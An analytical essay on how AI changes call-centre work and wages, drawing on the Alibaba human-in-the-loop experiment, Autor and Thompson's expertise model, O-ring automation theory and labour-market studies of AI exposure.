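Chatbots and phone menus have been taking simple inquiries from call centers for years. Contact Center Pipeline's *The Great Contact Center Standoff*, which draws on a survey of 192 organizations, reports that the typical service call in the United States now lasts more than seven minutes, 38 percent longer than in 2012. It attributes the increase to self-service handling more of the short, easy calls and to companies letting agents take longer for the sake of service, but its figures don't show how much each contributed. Staffing has not kept up, so callers wait longer, and a record share gave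 up in 2024. Whitehead's *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (2026) reports that leaders of South Africa's outsourcing industry also say AI leaves agents with harder problems that take longer.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, during August 2024. Halfway through the month, an AI system began answering standard chats for 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it. These chats were only about 6 percent of all chats. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the question was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in on their own. The researchers compared each type of chat with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

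| How the chat ended | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed it on for a technical reason | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change |
| Software passed it on because of frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |

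Wang and colleagues give somewhat different percentages for length, such as 40.8 for the frustrated customers, because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages, while the table converts those differences to percentages.

In the frustrated chats, the workers sent fewer messages and took less initiative to find a solution. Customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to come back within a week about the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats because the software often detected the frustration late. If so, the AI made some of these cases harder as well as selecting them.

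That conclusion is less secure than a randomized result would usually be, because the researchers assigned workers at random but not the ways in which chats went wrong. Some customers who lost patience with the AI would have lost patience with a person too, and matching on the type of customer and problem can't fully account for this. Chat length also includes the AI's part, and workers handled about three chats at once, so a chat that lasts 50 percent longer does not mean 50 percent more work.

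The experiment also found some relief for workers. In the chats that people still handled from start to finish, workers with the AI switched away to other customers less often. Those chats became 1.8 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The workers did not lose pay either, because Alibaba paid by the chat and counted the AI's chats in full, including the third that the AI finished without them. But the AI took so few chats that nobody spent the whole day on exceptions, and the study did not measure stress. Wang and colleagues note that a separate team of supervisors might step in sooner, but would face one annoyed customer after another and might lose touch with ordinary cases.

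Korean reports describe more strain. In *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces*, a 2026 article in The Korea Times, a bank agent with eight years' experience says customers show irritation about three times as often since bots took over routine inquiries. She also gets repeated calls from customers' AI assistants, which cannot pass the bank's identity checks. In a survey by a union research institute, 60.8 percent of call center workers said conditions had worsened after digital technology, including AI, was introduced. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions*, reports that 63.1 percent had dealt with customers' complaints about AI systems. These are workers' own impressions, and the survey's question about conditions covered far more than chatbots. Still, the accounts of customers who are already angry when they reach an agent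 are consistent with what happened at Alibaba.

Other workers are happier. Calabrio, which sells software to contact centers, surveyed more than 500 people who work in them and found that morale was improving as the job moved from scripts and speed toward complex conversations (IT Brief Australia, *Contact centres report rising morale but AI doubts grow*, 2026). A Greek agent quoted by Carrier Management (2025) no longer has to write notes or search through menus, and said AI had "taken [the] robot out of us." He is relieved because AI does the dull tasks within each call, whereas a chatbot takes away the easy calls. A call center can use both, and their effects on staff will partly offset each other. AI that helps within the call can also add work. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power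 company and found that AI saved them typing and memorizing but gave them new things to learn and comply with, and added psychological burdens.

Customers also send easy cases back to people. *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Australians in a survey by the communications company Twilio said they try to get past AI agents to a human. From January 2027, Californians will have a right to speak to a human agent, either within 15 minutes of asking or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). If many people use that right for simple questions, agents' cases will get easier on average, though some callers may be in a bad mood.

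### When harder cases make a better job

A case can be harder because it takes longer, because it takes more knowledge or because the customer is abusive. If it only takes longer, the worker needs more time and a higher rate per case, but her hour is worth the same as before. If it takes more knowledge, she can reasonably expect higher hourly pay, so the $1.50 rate in the example would be too low because it only restores her old $15. Abuse makes the hour worse but doesn't make her more skilled, so there is less reason to expect employers to pay for it.

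The effect of harder cases also depends on the worker's skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot filtered out people who were not interested. The less skilled agents took longer to finish their calls because the remaining customers were more difficult. The more skilled agents benefited, apparently because they could use the time and attention the chatbot had freed. If agents were paid by the call, the chatbot could therefore raise the pay of the more skilled and lower that of the less skilled. Workers also differ in whether they want harder work. Customer Experience Dive cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 60 percent of employees did not want to take on more complex tasks.

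Workers' discretion also matters, because demanding work with little control carries risks. Cabot's exceptions clerks got harder cases along with responsibility for whole accounts. Alibaba's workers had to follow standard procedures even in chats they took over from the AI. This may partly explain why they put less effort into helping angry customers.

Performance scores can also lower the pay of workers who handle hard cases. Union representatives in British call centers say that AI ratings of a call's sentiment can change variable pay by up to 40 percent, according to *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). If the software ignores customers' mood at the start of a call, agents who take over from a chatbot will lose pay because of the chatbot's failures. Workers felt less negative about the scoring where they could challenge their scores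 and managers could correct mistakes.

Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced a 700-person customer service department with AI, then hired a handful of people back for problems such as identity theft. The article also quotes one industry vision of "fewer, better trained and better paid human agents." Better pay would not give agents time to recover from difficult calls, however. A consultant at Deloitte told Customer Experience Dive that in extreme cases agents now get "edge case after edge case after edge case." ICMI makes a similar point about occupancy, which is the time agents spend handling contacts as a share of that time plus the time they spend waiting for the next one. An occupancy rate that people can sustain when the work is varied may be too high when every call is difficult.

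An employer can partly fix this by raising the threshold. In the invented department, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 would give people 200 more cases a day, enough to follow every hard case with an easy one. At one minute each, the extra cases would take 200 minutes, or half of one worker's day. The system would also make 3 mistakes instead of 13.

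## Pay when the machine takes the expert tasks

Work that takes more knowledge usually pays more, because fewer people can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, therefore predict that pay falls when a machine takes over the expert tasks in a job, because more people can do what remains. They predict that pay rises when the machine takes tasks almost anyone could do, because the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it.

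In slides for a 2026 lecture on the paper, Autor and Thompson compare crossing guards, whose median pay is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both prevent collisions. But people are paid for expertise only if it is scarce as well as useful, and most adults could learn to be a crossing guard with very little training.

### Who can do the remaining tasks

The model ranks tasks by how much expertise they need and places workers on the same scale, from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Workers are spread evenly along the scale, so 40 percent of them can do a task at 0.6.

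Each job bundles a hardest task with easier ones. A worker who can't do every task in her job that machines don't do produces nothing. Autor and Thompson don't model why jobs bundle tasks this way, but they give the example of travel expenses. Keeping receipts takes no expertise, yet professionals do it themselves because only the traveler knows why she spent the money.

Every job also contains generic tasks, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers. Anyone can do these, and the model assumes that machines never take them over. Jobs with a harder top task contain fewer of them. Among the tasks that do need expertise, machines take over the easiest first. The share of a job that machines do is then

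*α = min(ϕ, I) ÷ (θ(1 − ϕ) + ϕ)*

Here ϕ (phi) is the job's hardest task, and I is the hardest task that machines can do. The smaller of the two, min(ϕ, I), is the amount of the job that machines have taken over. The amount of generic work is θ(1 − ϕ), where θ (theta), a number above 1, sets how common such work is. The whole job is this generic work plus ϕ, the amount of work that needs expertise or did before machines took it over. In the model, α is also the share of the job's revenue that pays for the machines.

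If θ is 2, a job whose hardest task is at 0.95 has a total size of 2 × 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.05. When automation advances from I = 0.5 to I = 0.8, the machines' share rises from 0.5 ÷ 1.05 = 0.48 to 0.8 ÷ 1.05 = 0.76. The table compares this job with one whose hardest task is at 0.7.

| Hardest task | Automation | Machines' share of the job | Worker's time on tasks that need expertise | Workers who can do the job |
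|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 82% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 60% | 5% |

While machines are taking over the easier tasks in the job at 0.7, each worker produces more and her wage rises. When automation reaches 0.7, machines can also do the job's hardest task, and the wage drops suddenly. Only generic tasks remain, so new workers come in until the job pays no more than any other job that anyone can do. In this model, a worker whose pay is rising because software handles the simpler parts of her job has no assurance that the next version won't lower it.

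Taxi driving used to take a detailed knowledge of the streets, which satellite navigation made less necessary. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites an argument that such tools lower the barriers to skilled work, with Uber drivers as the example. The drivers who had learned the streets lose, but newcomers gain because the job pays more than the work they could get before.

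The job at 0.95 keeps its barrier, since only 5 percent of workers can do it before or after. Its wage depends on how much more it sells:

*wage = (1 − α) × the job's total revenue ÷ the number of people doing it*

The share of revenue that goes to workers, 1 − α, falls from 0.52 to 0.24. Nobody else can enter, so the number of workers stays the same, and revenue has to rise to 2.2 times its old level to keep the wage from falling. Each worker produces more with the machines' help, but selling more means lowering the price. If a 1 percent price cut brings in 4 percent more sales, as in Autor and Thompson's illustration, output has to rise to 2.9 times its old level (leaving aside changes in the rest of the economy). If the price cut brings in only 2 percent more sales, output has to rise to 4.8 times. If it brings in 1 percent or less, no increase in output is enough.

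Autor and Thompson assume that sales rise by more than 1 percent when the price falls by 1 percent, and that machines are productive enough for the experts always to gain. A "so-so" technology, which costs only slightly less than the people it replaces, could leave the experts worse off even though their work is still just as hard to enter.

Higher pay also does not mean more expert work or a job the worker likes better. The specialist at 0.95 now spends 60 percent of her time on tasks that need expertise, down from 82 percent, because machines have taken over some of those tasks but none of the generic ones.

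In the model, one worker also keeps all the tasks that remain in a job, but employers can divide those tasks among different workers. When Cabot Bank split the proof machine operator's job, check preparers ended up earning less than the operators had, and image balancers ended up earning more. The model cannot account for both results.

### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured how expert each task is by the words in government job descriptions. People avoid technical terms with outsiders unless explaining in ordinary words would take too long. The descriptions are meant for job seekers, so if the one for electricians mentions "conduits," the work probably involves something most people never deal with.

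Their score therefore depends on how rare a word is and how closely it is tied to one subject. "Elasticity" counts as expert because readers meet it almost only in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts as less specialized because it appears in literature, law and medicine. The frequencies come from a guide to the words in American school and college texts, in which "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer than "color." Autor and Thompson averaged the word scores within each task, then the task scores within each occupation. They also corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know, because a word like "mop" is rare in print but is not an expert term.

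They then compared the tasks the government listed for each occupation in 1977 with those it listed in 2018. The wording had changed almost everywhere, so they used a language model to convert each task's meaning into numbers and matched tasks whose numbers were close. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering it into a computer.

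Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, an expertise score one standard deviation higher went with about 14 percent higher wages in 1980 and 17 percent in 2018. But some scores are odd. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much, and some executives score low because phrases like "improve efficiency" contain no rare words. Following the same occupation over time reduces this problem, since a description that was vague in 1977 was probably still vague in 2018.

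### Bookkeepers and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson used these scores to compare changes in expertise, pay and employment in 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. An increase in expertise of one standard deviation was associated with about 18 percent higher wages, but most occupations changed much less than that. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations was associated with wages just under 2 percent higher and employment about 5 percent lower. Occupations that became more expert therefore tended to pay slightly more per worker but less in total.

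Separately from expertise, having 10 percent more tasks went with about 3 percent higher wages and 14 percent more employment. When a machine takes over a simple task, the remaining work is more expert on average, which tends to raise pay, but there are fewer tasks, which tends to lower it. Neither pattern helps much in predicting what will happen to a single occupation. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth that are left after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation.

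The accounting and inventory clerks show the pattern at its clearest. These are their numbers and their average hourly pay after inflation:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

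Inventory clerks earned more than bookkeepers in 1980, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 percent more. Average wages for all American workers rose by roughly a quarter over the same period; bookkeepers did somewhat better than that, and inventory clerks fell far behind.

One hour's pay for every bookkeeper in the country came to about $21 million in 1980 and $20 million in 2018. For inventory clerks, the total rose from $7.7 million to $18.4 million. Inventory clerking lost its expert tasks and became worse paid, but it employed almost three times as many people by 2018. Some of that growth probably had other causes, such as the spread of warehouses for online shopping.

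Comparisons like these cannot show that automation caused the changes. An occupation might take on more expert tasks because it was already attracting better-paid people. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were good at because the tasks follow explicit rules. About half of the tasks in the 1977 descriptions were routine, compared with two-thirds of the tasks that later disappeared and one-sixth of those that appeared.

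Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished. They used only the 1977 list of tasks, so later events could not have influenced the prediction. After allowing for differences between broad types of occupation, 127 occupations stood to lose expertise and 173 to gain it. Relative wages fell in the first group and rose in the second, by about the same amount for a given predicted change in expertise. They conclude that most routine tasks were among the less expert ones in their occupations. If so, computers took over the simpler part of a job more often than the harder part, although they took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work.

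### Where the evidence is weaker

Employment collapsed in four occupations that lost their expertise: telephone operators, textile machine operators, operators of lathes and similar machines, and a mixed group of office machine operators. The model predicts that employment rises when a job loses all its expert tasks, because anyone can now do the generic tasks that remain. But a telephone operator who no longer has to connect calls has very little left to do.

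Dropping the four changes little in the simple comparison of expertise and employment. An increase of 0.1 in expertise goes with about 5 percent lower employment if they are included and about 6 percent if they are not. In the test based on routine tasks, however, the link between predicted expertise and employment is clear only without them, and is close to zero when all four are included. The wage results hold up either way, so the evidence that automation raises pay by making a job more expert is stronger than the evidence that it reduces employment by doing so.

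Autor and Thompson leave out the four jobs because these jobs break the assumption that every job contains tasks no machine can do. But that assumption may hold for fewer jobs in the future than it did between 1980 and 2018. Greeting customers is one of their examples of a generic task, and chatbots already greet many customers.

Another difficulty is that limited demand could also explain the shrinking number of bookkeepers. The model attributes it to scarcity, since fewer people can do a harder job. But companies may need only so much bookkeeping, so they needed fewer bookkeepers once software made each one more productive. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible too. Training as a bookkeeper should lead to a good job if skilled bookkeepers are scarce, but if companies simply need fewer of them, the newly trained will compete for a shrinking number of openings.

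Nobody knows how demand would respond in most occupations. In an interview, the King's College London economist Bouke Klein Teeselink calls this one of the big open questions in economics (Singh 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise doesn't quite match the model either. In the model, the wage depends on the hardest remaining task, because that task decides who can do the job, but they measure the average of all the tasks. In the invented job at 0.95, the hardest task stays the same and the wage rises. With generic tasks counted as zero, the average expertise of the remaining tasks falls from 0.59 to 0.53, because generic tasks now make up more of the job. A study using averages would classify this job as having lost expertise.

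For the people in these jobs, the most important uncertainty is whether a fall in their occupation's average wage means that their own pay fell. Suppose ten inventory clerks earn $14 an hour, and a few years later the average is $12.60. All ten may have taken a pay cut, or all ten may still earn $14 while the warehouse has hired ten less experienced people at $11.20. In the second case nobody's pay has been cut, and the new clerks may be earning more than in their last job. The model predicts both that pay falls for the original workers and that less expert people enter. Autor and Thompson found signs of both in their data, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. The records describe occupations rather than individual workers, so the average pay of inventory clerks in 2018 does not show what became of the clerks of 1980.

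### The first test on AI

Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey applied the same idea to AI. They analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarizes the results. In occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, postings fell by 6.1 percent on average. Wages rose where AI could do the simpler tasks and fell where it could do the harder ones.

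In the summary's example of a gain, a human resources specialist hands the paperwork to AI and concentrates on difficult staff problems. Some of that gain might come from having more time for the part of the job that limits the overall result, even without any change in scarcity. The example of a loss is the junior software engineer, because writing code is the expert part of that job and AI is good at it.

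The wage effect appears to be small. Steele and Cruz describe slightly higher wages, over two and a half years, for jobs in which AI could do the lower-skill tasks. Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early. He told Singh that the comparison is between jobs with the same number of tasks that AI can do, which differ only in whether those tasks are the easier or the harder ones. The relative gain could mean that pay rose in jobs where AI can do the easier tasks, or that it fell less there than in the other jobs.

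King's College London does not say how many occupations fall on each side. In Anthropic's January exercise, the remaining tasks needed less schooling on average, which suggests that many occupations would lose expertise. But that exercise, like the study of job postings, relies on a prediction that AI will take over certain tasks.

Researchers call a task "exposed" if AI could do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. For a separate study of the UK, Klein Teeselink used other researchers' judgments of whether AI could do a task in half the time people need. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. The most widely cited ratings of this kind came from GPT-4. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) explains that GPT-4 scored each task 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 meaning that AI would need additional software to halve the time. These scores describe what the technology can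 do and leave out cost, company rules and whether anyone has tried it.

Steele and Cruz report that about 56 percent of the tasks in O\*NET scored at least 0.5 in the most cited ratings, but actual use appears much lower. They describe a measure by Anthropic's researchers that counts a task only if it scored at least 0.5 and people were using Claude for it in late 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average occupation scored 0.08. The measure leaves out every other AI system, so it understates AI use at work. Still, the gap is wide enough that many of the "exposed" jobs in a study ending in 2025 had probably lost few tasks to AI. Wages in those jobs may have moved because employers expected changes that had not yet happened.

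Ratings also disagree most on desk tasks, where this test needs them to be accurate. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores tasks by how easily developers could train an AI on them through trial and error. Its ranking of occupations has a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking from the GPT-4 ratings, but this falls to about 0.4 when tasks that need physical work are excluded. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both measures treating physical work as out of reach. Some disagreement is natural, since the two measure different things. But deciding whether AI takes the easier or the harder half of an accountant's job requires distinguishing between desk tasks, and a different way of rating them could move a job from the gaining side to the losing side. Steele and Cruz compared six projections of exposure, also found large differences, and averaged several of them for this reason. For a single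 trade such as translation, actual earnings are a more direct test.

Job postings improve on the older wage data by showing what an employer offers for a job today instead of an average over everyone who holds it. But they do not show what happens to the people already in the job. A lower offer may also be for a less qualified applicant, which would fit the model but would not mean that the same person now earns less.

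The model's prediction that AI will open skilled jobs to less skilled people has the least support so far. If it were right, exposed occupations should be hiring more juniors. In the UK, Klein Teeselink found that the more exposed occupations and companies hired fewer new people after ChatGPT's release, paid less and employed fewer juniors, mostly in high-wage industries and occupations. He thinks companies may be putting off hiring because they don't know whether they will need the people in a few years. The 39-country study is consistent with that, as job postings fell more in countries where laws make it harder to dismiss workers. If he is right, the fall in hiring is weak evidence of which tasks AI has taken over, and hiring could recover once employers know what they need.

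Losing simple tasks may hurt juniors even in jobs where it raises pay. Klein Teeselink points out that young people have traditionally learned their trade by doing the tedious work for modest wages. Autor and Thompson's model takes the number of people at each level of expertise as given, so it leaves out this training. If juniors no longer get the simple tasks, fewer of them will become experts, and the remaining experts may be paid more because they are scarcer. For a while, the higher wages would make it look as if the job had improved.

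A job can also change sides as AI improves. GPT-4's ratings describe what an early model could do, and newer models can do much more. The human resources specialist gained when AI took over the paperwork and left her the difficult staff problems. If AI becomes good at those too, her job will be like the one at 0.7, whose wage rose until machines could do its hardest task.

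## Pay when the remaining tasks limit the whole result

A human resources specialist who hands her paperwork to AI may earn more because she has more hours for difficult staff problems. Those may be the most valuable hours of her week if tidy records are worth little to a company that handles a dismissal badly.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The economist Michael Kremer worked out the general idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because one type of rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Kremer modeled production as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply:

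*output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n*

Suppose ten workers each do one task on a product, and a worker's quality is the chance of doing the task without a mistake that ruins the product. If every worker is 99 percent reliable, about 90 percent of the products are sound. If every worker is 95 percent reliable, only about 60 percent of the products are sound. One worker who fails half the time halves the number of sound products, even if the other nine are excellent.

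Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the multiplication to the tasks within one person's job. The worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among them. When a machine takes a task, she spends the freed hours on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra:

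*output = mᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

The job has n tasks, and machines of quality m do k of them. The worker divides her h hours equally among the rest and achieves quality a per hour.

In an invented example, a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Without machines, she spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task at quality m, she has 8 ÷ 3 hours for each of the other three, and output is (8/3)³ × m, or about 19m.

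| Tasks the machine does | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output if m = 2 | Machine quality above which this step raises output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 | |
| 1 | 2.67 | 19 × m | 38 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 × m² | 64 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 × m³ | 64 | 2 |
| 4 | | m⁴ | 16 | 8 |

The worker's own quality was 2 on each task, so the first machine is worth using even if it is less than half as good as she was. Each further machine has to be better than the one before, because she now has more time for each remaining task and does it better. The machine that takes the last task has to be four times as good as she was at the start. Goldfarb makes the same point in an interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*.

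In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm can't decide about each task separately, because automating one changes what it gains from automating the others. The firm may also automate several tasks at once even if machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine in the example costs 60 units of output a day. At a machine quality of 2.9, the firm does best automating no tasks. At 3, it does best automating three, because three machines would add 200 units and cost 180, while one would add only 41 and lose money.

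Third, the worker's income can rise. With machines of quality 2 doing two of the four tasks, she produces 64 units a day instead of 16, so the firm has more reason to keep her. An exposure index that adds up the tasks AI can do would count her job as half automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate job losses when the tasks in a job depend on each other like this.

These gains are large partly because the example unrealistically assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours, so a worker who doubled her hours on every task would produce sixteen times as much. If quality rises only with the square root of hours, the first machine has to be 65 percent as good as the person instead of 42 percent. If extra time doesn't improve the work at all, the machine has to be as good as the person, and the focus mechanism disappears.

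Seth Benzell, one of Goldfarb's interviewers, doubted that freeing up time always makes people better at their remaining tasks. A doctor who no longer has to diagnose, for example, may not get better at comforting patients. Goldfarb replied that doctors would at least spend more time with patients, but agreed that other people, with perhaps two to four years of training, might comfort them better. In that case the remaining work gains value, but those people get paid for it instead of doctors.

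Workers who were already good at the remaining task also gain the most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows that, as a result, a technology that at first narrows the gap between strong and weak workers can widen it as it improves. Suppose a worker's output is the product of their quality on two tasks. One worker has quality 4 on both and another has quality 2, so they produce 16 and 4. A machine of quality 4 on the first task leaves the stronger worker at 16 and raises the weaker one to 8. A machine of quality 10 raises them to 40 and 20, a wider gap than they started with. Generative AI narrowed the gap in seven of the ten experiments the paper lists, but in the paper's model those results are little guide to the effect of the next version.

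### Where the freed time goes

In the model, the worker always spends the freed time doing the remaining tasks better, but an employer may prefer that she make more items. If the worker in the example keeps spending two hours on each task, she finishes an item in six hours instead of eight and makes a third more of them. With a machine of quality 2, her output is then worth about 21 units a day, compared with 38 if she spends the extra time on quality. But if customers pay a flat price for anything that is good enough, the extra quality earns nothing, and the employer earns more by raising the quota, as warehouses can do with hourly picking targets. The worker then has less variety and no more time for any task than before.

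In the Alibaba experiment, customers gave slightly better ratings to the chats that workers with the AI still handled themselves, which is some evidence that freed time can improve the work. The improvement is small, but the AI took so few chats that it freed little time.

Other evidence points to longer working days. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Wei Jiang, Junyoung Park and colleagues compared Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, particularly where competition was strong and workers were poorly placed to keep the gains. The diaries don't show whether the extra hours went into better work or just more of it, but the finding casts doubt on the hope that AI will shorten the day by taking over part of the job.

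Pay records can miss a fall in hourly pay. Someone who earns $2,000 for a 40-hour week makes $50 an hour. If AI makes her more valuable, her weekly pay may rise to $2,100. But if she also starts finishing work in the evening and works 44 hours, she makes less than $48 an hour. Gans notes that people may work the extra hours because they enjoy the task, but also because of deadlines, hopes of promotion or pressure from a manager. A study of weekly salaries would record a raise in all of these cases.

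### Each worker worth more, but fewer of them

Whether the firm still needs as many people depends on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and the firm still sells about ten a day, it needs only one worker. If lower prices raise sales to more than 100 a day, it hires more workers. In general, an elasticity above 1 means more jobs and an elasticity below 1 means fewer.

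That rule assumes that the price falls as fast as the labor needed for each item. It often falls more slowly, because the firm has to pay for the machines or keeps some of the gain. Suppose twelve consultants each finish one project a month, for which clients pay $9,000. New tools let each of them finish three. The firm cuts its price to $6,000, and clients buy 24 projects a month instead of 12. Demand is elastic, since sales doubled after a price cut of a third, but the firm now needs only eight consultants.

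Each of the eight now brings in $18,000 a month, twice as much as before. The firm would lose that revenue if she left, so it can afford to pay more to keep her. But four experienced consultants are now looking for work, which makes a raise less likely. These two effects can coexist for a long time. According to Autor and Thompson, American proofreaders' relative wages rose by 15 percent from 1980 to 2018, even though 43 percent of their jobs disappeared after 2000. They attribute this to the greater expertise the remaining work requires.

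Bank tellers are the best-known example of demand making up for lost tasks. Cash machines took over much of the work of handing out money, and James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. For every 100 branches that had employed 2,000 tellers, there were now 143 employing about 1,860, so the new branches replaced most of the lost jobs. Cash machines were only part of the reason for the expansion, because states had also relaxed their limits on opening branches. Tellers also spent more of their time selling accounts and helping customers with problems.

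The number of tellers held up until the late 2000s, when there were about 600,000, so someone studying them in 2005 would have concluded that the job had survived automation. By the early 2020s there were roughly 350,000. Customers had begun to check balances, move money and deposit checks on their phones, and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one task but left people a reason to visit the branch, where a teller could sell them something. Phones removed that reason, so the tasks that tellers had kept lost much of their value too.

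A similar problem can arise across a whole economy, where everyone moves into the tasks that machines leave. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data make machines steadily more productive. When tasks depend strongly on each other, better machines raise the value of human work, but people also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which lowers that value. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly and wages stagnate. Wages keep growing only when tasks can replace each other easily enough, because automation then stops before it crowds people out. So the dependence between tasks that helps one worker in Gans and Goldfarb's model can hurt workers as a whole.

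### The last task

The worker in the four-task example is safest when the machine is far from being able to do her last task. Suppose it already does the other three, so that output is 8 × m³ with her and m⁴ without her, where m is the machine's quality. The difference is the output the firm would lose by replacing her. It is 256 units at a machine quality of 4, peaks at 432 at 6, falls to 343 at 7, and reaches zero at 8. She does the task equally well throughout, and the firm's output keeps rising. Since the firm would also save her wage, it would replace her somewhat before machine quality reached 8. Gans argues that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative to her is getting better.

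The firm also has the strongest reason to invest in automating the last task. Imas imagines that automating any single task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ the worker after spending the money, whereas automating the last task saves her entire wage. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk than their exposure scores indicate. A management consultant's job includes research, client meetings, presentations and several other tasks, so AI can do a good deal of it without replacing the consultant. A long-haul truck driver mostly drives, and companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks on some routes, where little work is left for a driver to concentrate on.

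The argument depends on a consultant's tasks being essential to each other. If a client would accept the AI's research and presentation without the meetings, having many tasks gives the consultant little protection. Goldfarb suspects that how essential tasks are to each other varies a lot between jobs, and says economists don't have good data on this yet, partly because their models usually assumed that tasks could replace each other.

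### AI on a few tasks or on most of them

The closest thing to a large test, by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), compares AI that affects a few of a job's tasks with AI that affects most of them. They contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything operators did, with a tool that files academic economists' expense reports. The operators lost their jobs, while the economists got more time for research. Two jobs with the same average exposure to AI can therefore have quite different prospects. A worker whose job has four tasks can concentrate on two of them if AI does the other two completely, but she has nowhere to move her time if AI does half of each.

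Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used 58 million LinkedIn profiles to measure the average and the concentration of AI exposure across each occupation's tasks at publicly traded American companies from 2014 to 2023. A language model identified the purpose of each AI system, such as forecasting fraud in car loans, from the profiles of employees who built such systems. The researchers then matched these purposes with the government's list of tasks for each occupation. They measured concentration as the average squared gap between each task's exposure and the occupation's average, so it is zero when AI affects every task equally.

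Companies may choose to use AI in jobs that are already shrinking or hard to fill. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues predicted each company's use of AI based on the universities it recruited from between 2005 and 2009. Some of those universities later produced many AI specialists, so companies that had long recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply. The researchers also measured an occupation's exposure to AI by what other companies' AI systems did.

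An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its company's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. A job that made up 10 percent of a company's staff would shrink to about 8.6 percent with the rise in exposure, or grow to nearly 10.8 percent with the rise in concentration. A rise in concentration therefore offsets about half the effect of an equally large rise in average exposure. The two usually rise together, so for many jobs the freed time reduced the loss but did not reverse it.

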